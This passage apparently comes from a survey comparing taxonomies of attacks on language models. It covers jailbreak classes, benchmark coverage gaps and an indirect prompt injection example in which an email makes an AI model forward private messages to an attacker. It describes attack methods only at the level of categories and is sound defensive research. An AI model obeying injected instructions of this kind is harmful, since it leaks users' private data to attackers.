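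Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide jailbreak defences into two main branches, detection and mitigation. (SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in security research.) Detectors examine the input, the output or the model's internal state. Mitigations change the input, the training, the model itself or the output. The branches overlap, because a filter that recognises a harmful answer usually blocks it as well. A method's published name may also not show where it belongs in the scheme. The perplexity filter in Hong and colleagues' software scores a model's possible answers, while the filter in the paper they cite for it scored prompts.

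Their scheme has no category for limits on what the model can access. Vassilev and colleagues emphasise such limits because they expect some attacks to succeed. For example, a developer can use separate models with different permissions, so that the one that reads outside documents cannot send email. This may protect the user better than another filter would, even though neither model becomes harder to fool and robustness tests would show no improvement.

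### Three sets of labels for jailbreaks

Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 papers and last updated their collection in May 2026. They used GPT-4.1 to help with a preliminary sorting by type of study, then assigned the labels by hand. They classified attacks, defences and the weaknesses in models that attacks exploit.

The taxonomy first divides attacks by the attacker's access to the model. Black-box attacks include rewording a prompt, searching for a better one, using another language model to write it, and spreading a request over several turns. White-box attacks either alter the model or use its internal values to compute a prompt. The taxonomy also lists nine main weaknesses in models, such as relying too much on instructions, giving way to emotional appeals and playing a role too faithfully.

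A method gets every label that applies. DRA, for instance, splits up a harmful request, hides the parts and has the model reassemble them. This exploits both fictional scenarios and ambiguous context, so it gets both labels.

The researchers then tested whether their categories predict results. They ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models with 100 harmful requests, and had three automatic judges score the answers. Each category's average depended heavily on which methods it included. On the models the researchers could run themselves, attacks written with the help of another language model seemed to have an advantage, but it reversed when they left out a single method, GPTFuzzer.

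A low attack success rate did not always mean that a model was safe, as the next table shows. Hosted models are commercial services, and local models are smaller, open models.

| Effect of the attack | Hosted models | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer became harmful | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answer became safe | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Net increase in harmful answers | 16.2 points | 0.9 points |

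The attacks caused new harmful answers about as often on the local models as on the hosted ones. But the local models had already answered many of the original requests, and they often failed to answer these once an attack had rewritten them, in some cases because they could not follow the new wording. The net increase in harmful answers on the local models was therefore small.

The choice of judge also affected the results. One defence, RPO, reduced harmful answers according to one judge and increased them according to another. Hong and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare results only when the model, attack, defence, requests and judge all match. Their tests covered only single-turn attacks, so they did not measure how well attacks in the multi-turn categories work.

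### An audit with 507 categories

Iyer and colleagues worked on a larger scale and aimed instead to find kinds of attack that no benchmark tests. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack that works on a finished model from 932 papers in a public database of security research on language models. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks.

Their taxonomy has 507 leaves, or lowest-level categories. Papers in the collection fall into 401 of them. The researchers added the other 106 for attacks they knew from elsewhere or thought possible, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

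Each leaf then gets one cell in a grid. The rows are the attacker's targets, taken from STRIDE, a checklist of threats used in software security. The columns are the defences that the attacks get around. For example, persuasion gets around safety training, and obfuscation gets around input filters. In the grid, H marks cells that the benchmark HarmBench covers at least in part, and A marks cells that two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both cover.

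| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, which gives Iyer and colleagues their main figure of 25%. That figure counts every cell equally, but the neglected cells are mostly small, and the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves (81%). This does not mean that the benchmarks test 81% of attacks, since HarmBench has only 18 methods for 364 leaves.

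Their most useful finding is that none of the three benchmarks, nor three others they checked, tests anything in the bottom row or the last column. Published attacks in these areas have made models produce 46 times as many tokens as normal or have succeeded 96% of the time. A company that relied on the standard benchmarks would not learn how exposed it is to these attacks.

Iyer and colleagues also write that the three benchmarks share no cells. HarmBench shares none with InjecAgent or AgentDojo, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells.

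The attacks in the literature are slowly becoming more varied. Attacks on safety rules fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that take control of systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. Some of the taxonomy's lowest-level categories are still very broad. The one for altered images holds 126 attacks, so the scheme leaves out most of the distinctions that researchers on image classifiers care about.

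A language model did 95% of the sorting into leaves. People checked 200 of its decisions and found 92% correct. Claude Opus 4.6 put 94.5% of these attacks in the same row as the original model did, but only 80.5% in the same cell. The row totals are therefore fairly reliable, but a cell with one or two leaves might be empty if another model did the sorting.

### Three attacks under seven schemes

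The table applies all seven schemes to three attacks. The first two date from 2013. Szegedy and colleagues' image attack tried to make a classifier assign a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack added keywords to malicious files. The third is an example from Vassilev and colleagues, in which an email contains instructions that make the recipient's AI assistant forward private messages to the attacker.

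| Scheme | Image attack | PDF attack | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Exploratory, integrity, targeted |
| Biggio and Roli | Integrity; specific error; perfect knowledge | Integrity; perfect or limited knowledge; can only add content | Integrity and privacy; targeted; little knowledge |
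| Vassilev and colleagues | Predictive, deployment, integrity, white-box: evasion | Predictive, deployment, integrity, white-box or grey-box: evasion | Generative, deployment, integrity and privacy, resource control: indirect prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Model access, attack staging | Model access, attack staging (with a surrogate in one version), evasion of a detector | Prompt injection, then theft of data |
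| OWASP 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency |
| Hong and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Bypass of defences; overreliance on instructions; function calls |
| Iyer and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Control of systems and tools, by indirect injection |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The two oldest schemes describe errors by classifiers, so they fit an email assistant only loosely. Szegedy and colleagues had no victim in mind, so "indiscriminate" is just the nearer of the two values. The distinction between specific and generic errors is meaningless for the PDF attack, because with a two-class detector there is only one wrong class for each file.

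The general schemes hardly distinguish the image attack from the PDF attack, and Vassilev and colleagues' index gives both the same number. Yet the image attacker needs a change that people cannot see, while the PDF attacker needs a file that still infects a computer, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. Only Biggio and Roli formally include such constraints in their description of an attack.

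Taxonomies of attacks on language models disagree about what "prompt injection" means. Vassilev and colleagues include jailbreaks typed by a user, because their index uses the term for all attacks by the main user. Iyer and colleagues reserve it for instructions that arrive through outside material and put jailbreaks in a separate category. A company told that a product protects against prompt injection therefore cannot tell which attacks are covered unless the seller names the taxonomy.

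The schemes also differ in scope, as their treatment of retraining a model to stop it from refusing requests shows. Hong and colleagues classify this as a white-box jailbreak, while Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a way to enable misuse that requires control of the model. Iyer and colleagues exclude it, along with 413 other attacks on training that their software had found.

### One label or several

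Giving each attack a single label ensures that it is counted only once. The 507 leaves of Iyer and colleagues therefore add up across rows and columns, and an empty cell is informative. With several labels per attack, the totals exceed the number of attacks, and a method with three labels affects three averages. Allowing several labels also leaves more room to assign them generously. Hong and colleagues record the weaknesses that an attack "plausibly" targets, and they acknowledge that labels cannot prove how an attack works.

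But giving each attack a single label can make known attacks look missing. The grid has no leaf for stealing private information through indirect injection, even though the forwarded emails are a published example and two benchmarks test for this kind of theft. This is probably because a rule places any attack that requires the model to act, such as by sending an email, in the row for control of systems and tools. Someone who read only the row for private information would wrongly conclude that attackers do not use indirect injection to steal it.

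Several labels are therefore better than one for describing an attack, and especially for choosing defences. In the case of the forwarded emails, defenders need protection against injected instructions, leaks and excessive permissions, as the three OWASP entries suggest. Counting attacks requires a single main label for each, chosen by a published rule, but the other labels should stay in the data so that readers can check whether an empty cell is really empty.
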